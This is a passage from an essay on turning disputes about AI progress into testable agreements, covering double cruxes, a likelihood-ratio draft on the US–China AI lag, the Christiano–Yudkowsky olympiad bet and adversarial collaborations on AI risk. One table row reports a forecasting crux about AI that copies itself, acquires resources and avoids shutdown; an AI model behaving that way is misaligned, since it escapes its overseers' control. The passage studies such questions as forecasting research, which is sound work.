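A good summary can also identify something to measure. In late 2021 the AI-safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. In the transcript of a discussion they had with Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, Yudkowsky describes the Wright brothers' first aeroplane as something that simply happened one day, outside any trend. Cotra used the same example to restate Christiano's view, saying that he would expect smooth progress in things that many people were working hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in how high a machine could fly. From that summary, both men could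 at least see which kind of quantity to look at.

### Looking for a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a disputant's mind on the main claim. Sabien's *Double Crux* describes how two people can look for a crux they share, a method he and his colleagues taught at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. One person believes A and the other doesn't. They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about, where the first person would give up A if B turned out to be false and the second would accept A if B turned out to be true. They can then investigate B, which may be much easier to check than A.

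Suppose a supporter of a six-month pause by American AI companies thinks China is more than nine months behind, an opponent thinks the lag is shorter, and each would change their mind about the pause if they were wrong about the lag. The length of the lag is then a double crux. But the people in Washington who could not tell Qian how large a lead would be enough had no such threshold. A useful early question is, "If the lag turned out to be twelve months, what would you do differently?" If the answer is "nothing", the lag is the wrong subject for the agreement.

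Sabien assumes that both people using the method are humble about what they know, argue in good faith and want to find out who is right. Many beliefs also rest on several reasons, so no single discovery would overturn them, and a shared crux may be impossible to check for ten years. The evidence that the method works comes mostly from people who teach or practise it. Sabien marked the version in CFAR's handbook "Preliminary/tentative", and one sceptical reader suspected that the method helps mainly by giving people something to do other than trying to win.

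When two people draft an agreement about a forecast, B only needs to shift both of their views by an amount they can state. It doesn't have to overturn either view.

### Choosing what to observe

The parties now list things they could observe by a certain date. For each, they write down all the possible outcomes, and each side gives every outcome a probability on the assumption that its own view is right. This probability can differ from a person's overall forecast, which also allows for the chance that their view is wrong. Someone who is 80% sure of view A, and who gives an outcome a 10% chance if A is right and a 45% chance if B is right, would enter 10% in the agreement, even though their overall forecast is 17% (illustrative figures).

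Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to agree on a bet because each thought his view fitted the present world well and wanted to forecast by extending current trends. Yudkowsky imagined himself protesting, "No that is MY trend, you don't get to follow it", and the bet falling through. Cotra suggested taking a set of performance measures and betting on whether more than a certain number would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break in a trend, and preferred to look for questions on which Christiano disagreed with superforecasters.

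His preference makes sense for disputes about China too. If both sides forecast by extending Epoch's trend line, neither side gains support when the trend continues. We should give a view credit when its supporters correctly predict something that a person with no particular theory would not.

The parties then drop any observable on which their probabilities hardly differ. Both might give 90% to another Chinese company publishing the weights of a flagship AI model in 2027, in which case the release would favour neither side, however much attention it got. A reasonable rule is to keep an observable only if at least one outcome is twice as likely on one view as on the other. (Both figures are illustrative.)

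### A draft on the US–China lag

In this example, view A is that Chinese companies can follow but not lead, and that chip controls will increasingly hold them back. View B is that they are about to catch up and take the lead. The two sides have agreed to check the lag in late 2027. The table shows the probability each side gives to each result, and how each result would change the beliefs of two readers, one who starts at 50% for A and one who starts at 80%. All figures and dates in this draft are illustrative.

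| Lag | On view A | On view B | Likelihood ratio | Belief in A, from 50% | Belief in A, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under three months | 10% | 45% | 4.5 to 1 for B | 18% | 47% |
| Three to nine months | 50% | 45% | about 1.1 to 1 for A | 53% | 82% |
| More than nine months | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 for A | 80% | 94% |

The agreement might then read as follows, with the lag defined as in the earlier sample criterion for whether China has caught up:

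1. *Measure.* The lag is the average over the last quarter of 2027, by Epoch's point estimates on 15 January 2028. A Chinese lead counts as a lag of zero.
2. *Movement.* If the lag is under three months, both parties multiply their odds for B by 4.5. If it is more than nine months, both multiply their odds for A by 4. If it is anywhere from three to nine months, the result is inconclusive and neither party will cite it as support.
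3. *Judge.* A person whom both parties have named applies these rules and publishes the result by 31 January 2028. If the wording leaves the result open, the judge gives a probability for each band instead of picking one.
4. *Broken instrument.* If Epoch has stopped publishing the index, the judge uses CAISI's aggregate score. If that is unavailable too, the agreement is void.
5. *Amendments.* Both parties must sign and date any change. They may clarify the wording until 30 September 2027, but may not change the bands or the probabilities.
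6. *Excuses.* Changes to the chip rules, delayed releases and unreleased AI models do not affect the result. A war that stops chip exports from Taiwan voids the agreement.
7. *Limits.* No result will count as evidence about what the Chinese government wants, or about whether export controls are good policy.

Without the second clause, the middle band would cause the most trouble. Epoch's measured lags for Chinese AI models average seven months, and scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3 was about five, so a result between three and nine months would surprise nobody. Supporters of A would say that China was still behind, and supporters of B that it was still close. Both sides can see in advance, from their own probabilities, that such a result would do little to support either view.

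The test has about an even chance of settling nothing. The parties might learn something from a result inside the band if they split it in two. If A gives 20% to three to six months and 30% to six to nine, and B gives 30% and 15%, a result in the lower half favours B by 1.5 to 1 and one in the upper half favours A by 2 to 1. Narrower bands also reduce the jump at the edges, where a difference of a few days can turn an inconclusive result into one that counts 4.5 to 1. But each party must give another probability for every band added, and people are seldom sure enough of their own views to give many honestly.

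Even a clear result would not end the dispute. Someone who starts at even odds would need six or seven independent tests of this quality to reach 20 to 1, calculated by adding logarithms as in the earlier examples. Agreeing on several different tests for 2027 would be better than repeating this one every year until 2033.

The sixth clause deals with auxiliary assumptions. Supporters of A expect the chip controls to last, and if Washington dropped them in spring 2027, they would want to call off the test. The parties could allow that by making the agreement conditional on the controls. As written, the clause requires supporters of A to include the chance of a policy change in their probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%. Either choice is fair if the parties make it at the start.

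It also helps if, on the day of signing, each party writes the paragraph they will publish after each of the three possible results. Anyone who can't write the concession will learn that they don't accept the terms.

### A separate test for racing

We can't tell from the lag whether the Chinese government is racing to AGI, so that claim needs its own observables. These should be actions a government would take if it believed in AGI, but probably wouldn't take if it only wanted good products. The probabilities below are illustrative.

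| Sign by the end of 2027 | If China is racing | If it is not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of China's AI compute visibly serves state-directed projects | 40% | 4% | 10 to 1 |
| The government orders leading companies to stop publishing weights | 45% | 15% | 3 to 1 |
| A senior leader calls for AGI in a speech | 70% | 55% | about 1.3 to 1 |

Under the two-to-one rule, the parties would drop the speech. They would probably have argued over its translation anyway, because the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI". The other two signs overlap, since a government that takes over the companies' compute may also stop their releases, so the parties can't simply multiply 10 by 3.

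A government that is racing may hide it. Suppose the 40% for the first sign comes from two equally likely cases. Outsiders would see the sign 75% of the time in an open race, but only 5% of the time in a secret one. The chance that they see nothing is then 60% if China is racing and 96% if it isn't, so seeing nothing is evidence against a race by 1.6 to 1. If secrecy were impossible, it would be evidence against one by almost 4 to 1. Someone who is certain that any race would be secret has to give the sign 5% if China is racing, hardly more than the 4% if it isn't. Seeing the sign or not seeing it would tell them almost nothing, so they should propose a different one. They can't treat the sign's absence as a reason to believe in a race.

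Large data centres are relatively hard to hide because they need power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Secrecy can also be a sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A test for racing could therefore include whether leading Chinese researchers suddenly stop publishing, with a written rule for which researchers count and for how many months they must publish nothing.

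### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed on one test, which was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for high-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their estimates of the chance that a system built before the contest would do so in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put it at 8%, and Yudkowsky, who had just heard of a public forecast of 8%, put it at 16% or more.

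Christiano also put the chance of an AI system solving the hardest problem below 4%. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or problem 3 for certain combinations of subjects, so that nobody could choose it after seeing the results. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this.

Christiano then wrote down how people should update on the result. A gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast, so it would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, a bit being a doubling of the odds. If no AI system won gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because the ratio would be 0.92 to 0.84 in his favor, or about 1.1 to 1. He thought a gold might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. He did not say how far the absence of a gold would lower them, but his 8% forecast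 of a gold implies that the first would have had to fall to about 23.7% and the second to about 28.3%.

A reader objected that nobody should double the weight they give Yudkowsky because of one contest, and proposed multiplying it by 1.05 instead. Christiano mostly agreed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question for more than a few hours, so the bet tested their quick judgments as much as their views of AI.

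He also listed what a gold medal would not show. For example, companies had invested little in proving theorems by computer, so a jump there would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields. Yudkowsky would gain nothing from a silver or bronze. That clause was useful in July 2024, when Google's systems reached silver standard and someone posted "It's over" on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market for the bet on the prediction site Manifold.

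The original wording was ambiguous. Christiano had written about an AI system built before the contest, and Yudkowsky about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Traders on the Manifold market disagreed over whether a new AI model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano answered that he would judge only by the 2025 contest, and shortly before it he posted much more detailed rules. He would give no partial credit, and a company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. If a company would not disclose how long its system had run, and the design seemed to benefit from long runs, he would assume the system had broken the time limit. He added that he would have given a probability of 10% instead of 8% on something like Yudkowsky's reading.

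In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that both solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance, a fair reason to be cautious about OpenAI's score. But the bet needed only one valid gold, and the olympiad's coordinators had graded Google's proofs. Google had given its model a collection of solved problems and general hints, which Christiano's rules did not forbid. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the market resolved "yes" and he confirmed it.

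The written terms made it clear enough that Yudkowsky won on the gold. Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, and it did not. But that doubt can't be scored against Yudkowsky, who never gave a probability for that problem.

The two men's conclusions are much less clear. Christiano had foreseen almost exactly this result, a gold in some of the years with the hardest problems unsolved, and had written that his update would then be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction." He didn't say how limited, and neither man seems to have published new probabilities after the contest, so an outsider can't tell whether Christiano's 25% became 27% or 39%. We would know if he had also written down in 2022 the probability he would move to after this result. Looking back on his forecast shortly before the contest,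 he thought he had overestimated how hard the problems were, as people often do in their own field, and that a wish to be consistent had kept his final figure down.

The exam was also a poor test of new abilities. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, while earlier AI systems had solved problems rated 30 and 40. The new systems had mainly shown that they could write five proofs in a row without a gap. Greg Burnham, who wrote the article, was not making excuses after the fact, because he had raised this concern before the contest. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) quotes his forecast, which gave Google's specialised system AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, almost all of it from the chance that the problems would be easy, and warned that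 such a gold would not be much of an update.

An easy exam does not excuse Christiano's miss, though, because his 8% already allowed for a lucky year, which he had considered the most likely route to a gold. He had expected a gold to come from a traditional theorem prover, but OpenAI said that it had used a general-purpose language model. thebayesian (2025), in *thebayesian's shortform*, found the use of a general-purpose model much more surprising than the medal. The bet's terms did not distinguish between the two kinds of system, so the difference could not affect how the bet resolved.

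A difference of a few words reversed the result in another Manifold market on the same contest. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "no" on 29 July because it required an AI model that some members of the public could already use.

### What money adds

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked their credibility, not money. Betting money makes it costly to state a probability one doesn't believe, and people tend to read the terms more closely when they are about to risk money. Any price between their two forecasts would have suited both. In an illustrative $100 bet priced at 12%, Yudkowsky would put up $12 and Christiano $88, and each would expect to gain $4 by his own probabilities.

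For the draft on the Chinese lag, the supporter of A could pay the supporter of B an illustrative $1,000 if the lag is under three months, and receive the same amount if it is more than nine. Neither would pay if the lag falls in between. Based on their own probabilities, the supporter of A expects to win $300 on average and the supporter of B $350.

A bet also leaves a record. After the olympiad, one commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* wrote that the headline result gave anyone who had been paying attention no reason to change their views. That is easy to say afterwards, and others objected. But he had bought into the prediction market at about 20%, and one of the people questioning him then believed him.

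People can pay a lost bet without changing their minds, so an agreement should state the change in belief separately from the payment. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet between a LessWrong user and Michael Vassar, with Mowshowitz as adjudicator in case they disagreed. Vassar asked his opponent how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating".

A bet can also mislead others about what the bettor believes. An investor in American AI companies might bet on a Chinese lead as insurance, without expecting one. Long bets tie up money, as a trader on the olympiad market complained within days of its opening. Yudkowsky expected some of the events he and Christiano disagreed about to come shortly before the end of the world, when winnings would be of little use. People who can't or won't bet can still publish their probabilities beforehand, along with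 what they would concede if wrong, which has most of the same benefits.

### Reasons people give for refusing

Some people refuse to make such an agreement because they think their view is too rich for one number. Yudkowsky was confident about where AI would end up, but much less so about what would happen each year on the way. That is coherent, since one can know that a ball will reach the bottom of a hill without knowing its path. But if a view makes no difference to what its supporters expect by 2028, then nothing that happens by 2028 can support it, and they should stop citing new releases in its favour. Christiano thought that worldviews are seldom falsified outright and are more often "modestly undermined". If so, using a single number is fair to the view, provided that the parties keep the agreed movement modest and use several questions.

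A second worry is that the tests could be gamed. Yudkowsky expected benchmark trends to continue partly because developers aim at benchmarks. He thought people's sense of how intelligent a system is would be harder to fool, but also much harder to measure and bet on. An agreement between two writers will hardly change what Moonshot does. But if a government tied its chip rules to a lag of nine months, Chinese companies might hold back their best results to look harmless, and American companies that wanted tighter rules would have a reason to dispute the measurements. The parties can reduce the problem by using private tests, or by having the judge pick tests at random from a long list after the AI models are out. Picking at random makes the result noisier, so the parties should do the picking before they set their probabilities for the bands, or allow for the noise in those probabilities.

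The hardest people to persuade to sign an agreement are those who gain from vagueness. A company that sells chips to China does better if nobody can show that the controls work, and a company that wants subsidies does better if China keeps looking like a threat, so neither has much reason to commit to a number. A refusal is only weak evidence of bad faith, because busy and honest people refuse too. If one side refuses, the other can still publish its own probabilities for each band, add its best guess at the refusing side's, and invite corrections. If none come, the side that published has bound only itself, and its guess about its opponents remains a guess. But readers can see which result would count against that side, and check in January 2028 whether it keeps its word.

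## What happened when opponents agreed on a test

Scientists have made agreements of this kind for decades, so there is some evidence of how well they work. In an adversarial collaboration, a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular, opponents design a study together and state beforehand what each expects. *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the aim as reaching a shared belief. Few collaborations get that far, but opponents may still learn what they really disagree about, or leave a record that lets other people judge them.

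### Kahneman and his opponents

In 1983 Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Another psychologist, Ralph Hertwig, attributed the error to how the question was asked. He expected it to disappear if people estimated how many women in a group fit each description. He also thought some readers took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group.

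The two men agreed on a series of experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig proposed two clearer wordings, "and are" and "who are", and predicted that the error would disappear with both. Kahneman agreed about "who are" but not "and are". The three published the results in a 2001 paper. Asking for numbers of people did not remove the error by itself, whatever the wording. With Hertwig's wordings the error disappeared, but only when the list also contained unrelated filler items. Kahneman and Hertwig interpreted this differently, and the paper gives both interpretations. In a 2022 lecture Kahneman joked that people gain 15 IQ points when they see a result they don't like, because they suddenly think of explanations that hadn't occurred to them.

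A later collaboration went better. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked people about their mood at random moments, found that it keeps rising beyond that income. He and Kahneman reanalysed his data, again with Mellers, and published their findings in 2023. Happiness levelled off at high incomes only among the least happy people, about a fifth of the total. Kahneman and Deaton's questions could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones, and Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he looked at averages.

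Both men changed their position and signed a joint conclusion. It probably helped that each had been partly right and that a single dataset could show where. Part of the dispute over how far China lags may be similar, since the two sides sometimes describe the same scores in different units. Reanalysis can't settle the dispute over who will lead in 2035, because the data don't exist yet.

### Two theories of consciousness

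An ambitious adversarial collaboration tested two theories of how brain activity produces conscious experience. Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network affect one another, and its supporters look for consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process.

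Supporters of both theories met in 2018 and worked out predictions with a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate consortium. They registered the design, the predictions and what each outcome would mean before collecting the data. The consortium then showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three methods. *Nature* published the results in April 2025.

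| Question | IIT | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | mainly at the back | at the front too | both, but the front held little about some details |
| How long does the activity last? | as long as the picture is visible | a burst when it appears and another when it vanishes | it lasted at the back, and the second burst was mostly missing |
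| Which areas synchronise? | areas at the back, throughout | front and back, briefly | no lasting synchrony at the back, some between front and back |

Each theory passed some tests and failed at least one that its own supporters had approved. The leading supporters of both theories kept their views. When the consortium presented early results in 2023, Melanie Boly, who works on IIT, said the results supported the theory's general claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to press reports that treated it as a leading theory, and argued that the experiments had not tested its core ideas.

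The signatories had a point that the predictions were far from the core of the theory, but by that argument IIT's failed prediction shouldn't count against it either. The agreement specified which results would support or undermine each theory, but not how much missing one prediction out of three should weaken a theory, so each camp could decide afterwards that its own successes mattered most.

### Fixing the size of the update

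In *Accelerating scientific progress through Bayesian adversarial collaboration* (2023), Andrew Corcoran, Jakob Hohwy and Karl Friston argued that the hope of refuting a theory outright had held adversarial collaborations back. They proposed that opponents measure how far each study shifts the odds between their theories.

Each side turns its theory into a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible set of data. If the theory leaves some quantity open, such as the strength of an effect, the model spreads its probability over the plausible values. After the experiment, the researchers calculate how probable the data were under each model. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines the size of the update, so nobody has to negotiate it once the result is in. Opponents can also combine the ratios from independent studies over many years. Before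 choosing an experiment, they can simulate several and pick the one likely to separate the models most.

The method penalises vagueness. Suppose, for illustration, that forecaster A expects China's lag to be about seven months and forecaster B expects three, each with a bell curve whose standard deviation is two months. Forecaster C considers every lag from zero to 24 months equally likely. If the lag turns out to be six months, A beats B by about 2.7 to 1 and C by 4.2 to 1. B also beats C, by about 1.6 to 1, despite missing by three months, because C spread the probability so thinly.

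For a dispute about forecasts, this ratio is more useful than a list of passes and failures. But it only works if both sides commit to numbers, which is difficult for people whose theories are mostly prose. It also compares only the models being considered, so one model can fit the results much better than the others and still be wrong. The calculation shows how far the odds should move, but people may change their minds by a different amount.

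### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The people who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament tried something similar with AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other eleven, who were concerned about the risk, were AI-safety researchers and others who knew the field well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

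The participants read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. Their main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their risk estimates. Most of these were due to be resolved by 2030.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned estimate was 250 times the sceptical one at the start and still about 167 times at the end. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said that politicians and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

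For each possible crux, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the risk of catastrophe if it did. The institute calculated the risk if it did not. The table shows the medians for five of the questions, with the concerned group's median first in each cell.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 22.8%, 0.10% |
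| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 0.10% | 32.4%, 0.10% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 0.20% | 18.9%, 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | 23.8%, 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 0.10% | 25%, 0.10% |

The medians in a row can come from different people, so they aren't always consistent with each other. People often cite economic growth in arguments about AI risk, but by the medians in the last row, fast growth would not have changed anyone's estimate.

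The first question was the best crux. The institute illustrates it with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. The pair's combined forecast put the chance of that finding at 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by their chances gives an expected gap about one point smaller than the current one. The institute, which measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, puts the reduction at 1.2 points, or about 5%.

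The best question that 22 capable people found in two months would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents. Some questions would widen the disagreement. For example, if the named alignment researchers don't become less worried, the concerned group will worry more, but most sceptics don't care what those researchers think. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds.

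Part of this follows from the rule that nobody should expect their own belief to rise or fall on average. To be consistent, someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. People who disagree this much about 2100 also have little reason to expect that events before 2030 will bring them together. But the institute later found better questions by interviewing specialists. Eight superforecasters judged the ones due in 2030 to be, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

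### A crux that may already have resolved

The mathematics question in the table may have resolved early. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. This question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI credited the proof to an internal AI system and supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

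Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), presents the problem as solved. Around the same time, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the Clay institute requires that a solution appear in a qualifying outlet, stay published for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. By that standard, the problem can't count as solved before September 2028. The Lean version of the proof makes an error in the reasoning much less likely, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the prize problem.

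The Forecasting Research Institute appointed a panel to decide whether an AI system was responsible for the key pieces of a solution. The institute's wording doesn't specify who decides that a solution exists, or whether the date that counts is when the proof appears or when it is accepted. One more sentence would have settled both points: "A solution counts on the day its proof appears, if the Clay institute or a named panel of mathematicians later accepts it."

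The gap in the wording matters little here, because both groups had also written down how much the event would change their view of the risk. By the medians in the table, it would barely change either group's view, and the sceptics had thought it twice as likely as the concerned participants did. Anyone who now presents the proof as a victory for one side has to explain why the participants didn't expect it to be one.

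### Joint statements and a bet

Opposing AI forecasters have also published together without agreeing on a test. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, became the best-known alternative to the *AI 2027* scenario. They expect AI to change the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, has a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

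In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues listed what they and three AI 2027 writers agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet did, consider alignment unsolved, and want governments to watch for companies that secretly let AI systems improve themselves. They also agree that AI which could do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

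That last point narrows the dispute, because much of the remaining disagreement is about when such AI will arrive and how quickly it could spread. But this list of agreements doesn't commit either side to changing its mind after a particular event.

Narayanan has come closer to such a commitment. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls an interview in which Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Several companies sold AI agents for everyday errands in those years. Whether any of them met his condition depends on which errands count and how often the agent may fail, and he would have to decide both after the fact.

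Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI industry claims, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on a test at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the result, because a criterion like "good enough for a Pulitzer" needs someone to interpret it.

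At those odds, Brundage needs the chance of AI succeeding to be at least about 91% to break even. If AI falls short, observers will learn that Brundage was overconfident, assuming he made the bet for its expected value. If it succeeds, they will learn less about Marcus, because he could have accepted the terms while thinking success quite likely. If each man had also published his own probability, observers would learn more about both from the result.

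### When the event has happened and the wording fails

In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket let people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes in public since the Russian invasion. At a NATO summit in June he wore a black jacket with matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit, though others disagreed. Under the market's rules, the outcome depended on a consensus of credible reporting, but the rules did not define a suit.

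Polymarket leaves disputed results to the holders of a cryptocurrency token, who vote in proportion to their holdings. They ruled "no" on a market with more than $200 million in trades, and losing traders complained that the voters could have bet on the outcome themselves. The rules lacked a definition of "suit", perhaps as a matching jacket and trousers, and a ban on judges with money at stake. "Caught up" is at least as vague as "suit", and most of the people who publicly judge whether a rival has caught up in AI have a stake in the answer.

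A dispute over an AI bet ended more happily. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that AI image generators would soon be able to draw complicated scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. They chose five descriptions, and Alexander would win if an AI system got at least three of them right by June 2025, with ten attempts at each. Three months later he announced that he had won with pictures from Google's Imagen, although he had asked for robots instead of people because Imagen would not draw people.

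Readers objected to the robots and to details in the pictures. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff judge the results, and they decided against Alexander. He withdrew his claim, then declared victory again in July 2025 with pictures from a newer OpenAI system. The original terms didn't name a judge or cover substitutions, and the bet continued mainly because Alexander accepted an outsider's verdict against him.

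Some gaps in a test's wording are visible well before the deadline. Metaculus' *Will ARC find that GPT-5 has autonomous replication capabilities?* (2023) names the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team became a separate organisation, METR, later that year. The Forecasting Research Institute's similar crux covers ARC's team "or a project with similar objectives", so it still applies after the change of name. However, it leaves unclear how capable the AI system must be. A reader of the institute's post asked whether the system would have to break into secure computing clusters and run itself across them, which would be much harder than the other abilities on the list. One sceptic in the study had the opposite worry, that evaluators might answer "yes, but only barely". With four years to go, the institute could still publish an example of a clear yes and a clear no.

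### Which benefits the evidence supports

The evidence that these agreements change minds is weak. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who took part in such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had shifted their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. These are self-reports, and people who agree to work with an opponent are probably more open-minded than most, yet only a third reported a clear change. The happiness study shows that opponents can change their minds, but the AI-risk study shows that two months of serious effort may achieve almost nothing.

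There is better evidence that opponents end up stating their disagreement more clearly. In the survey, some researchers said they had learned under which conditions each side's intuition holds. In the AI-risk study, both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the dispute. The groups also found that much of their disagreement concerned timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045. But no study seems to have compared these projects with ordinary conversations of the same length, so the written test may be only part of the reason for the added clarity.

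The strongest case for agreeing on a test is the public record it leaves, which readers can use even if none of the opponents change their minds. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025), researchers with three rival hypotheses about politics and stubbornness registered two studies with 6,181 participants in total, and found only very weak links between people's ideology and how readily they updated on evidence.

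The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* repository contains the anonymised forecasts from the AI-risk study and the code for analysing them. A sceptic with the alias Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She gave a 15% chance that, by 2030, AI would play a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks and a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her estimate of the risk would stay at 3% either way, so if such attacks happen, neither she nor her critics can claim that her forecast committed her to changing it.
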